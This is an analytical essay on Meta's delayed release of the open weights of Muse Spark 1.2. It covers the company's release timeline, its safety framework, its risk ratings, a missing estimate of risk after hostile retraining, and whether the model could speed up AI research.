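Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October, about nine weeks after promising them (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The model has 816 billion weights, twice as many as Llama 3.1, but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Its licence is less generous than Muse Glimmer's, but its commercial terms let many developers, though not all, use the model for free.

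Meta had already released stronger models. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without deciding whether to publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October, it introduced its most capable models yet in *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) and offered Muse Wonder through its API. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights.

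| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open from launch |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed at launch, open from 15 October |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | No decision announced at launch |

Meta seems to be publishing small models immediately and a large one only after it has something better to sell. The delay protects the short lead that Zuckerberg considers valuable. It can also help with safety, because Meta can watch how people misuse a model through its own interface before releasing a version it cannot recall. But Meta has not presented the delay as a safety measure or promised to follow the same pattern in future.

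The biological risk that kept the first Muse Spark closed would also have been an obstacle to releasing version 1.2 openly, unless Meta had made the model less capable in biology. Before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 was high-risk for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta could not rule out the same rating for cyberattacks. Meta said that Muse Spark Open had received additional safety training because of the open release, had strong safeguards, and met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta did not explain how this framework related to the Advanced AI Scaling Framework it had used in July.

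Extra training is a weak answer by itself, because users can retrain the model. Meta released tools for retraining alongside the weights, including support for reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). This is normal for an open model, and most people will use the tools harmlessly. But the April framework required an estimate of how dangerous the model could become after hostile retraining, and the company did not include one in its announcement. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

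The announcement also did not mention AI research automation, only "the most severe risks". The reports from April, June and July all assessed closed deployments: Meta AI, a chat interface, and an interface for programmers. The July assessment is the closest substitute for an assessment of an open release, because programmers could connect Muse Spark 1.1 to their own tools, but they could not retrain it as they could an open model. If version 1.2 was only slightly better at research, it would probably have received the same "moderate or lower" rating, and AI research automation would not have prevented its release.

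The immediate danger from publishing this model's research ability is probably small. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, producing a token means reading about 42 gigabytes, and each computer can read 1,200 gigabytes a second. If the two take turns, they can produce at most

1,200 / 42 ≈ 29 tokens a second

which is enough for a programmer's assistant but far too slow for a laboratory staffed by AI. Companies and states with data centres could run thousands of copies, but many of them already have models that are at least as good.

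Releasing the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 or Muse Wonder would be harder to justify. Wang described version 1.3 as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta had justified its low ratings in April and July partly by noting that its models trailed their rivals. If Wang is right, that argument no longer applies, and Meta would need new tests of AI research automation before it could responsibly publish either model's weights.
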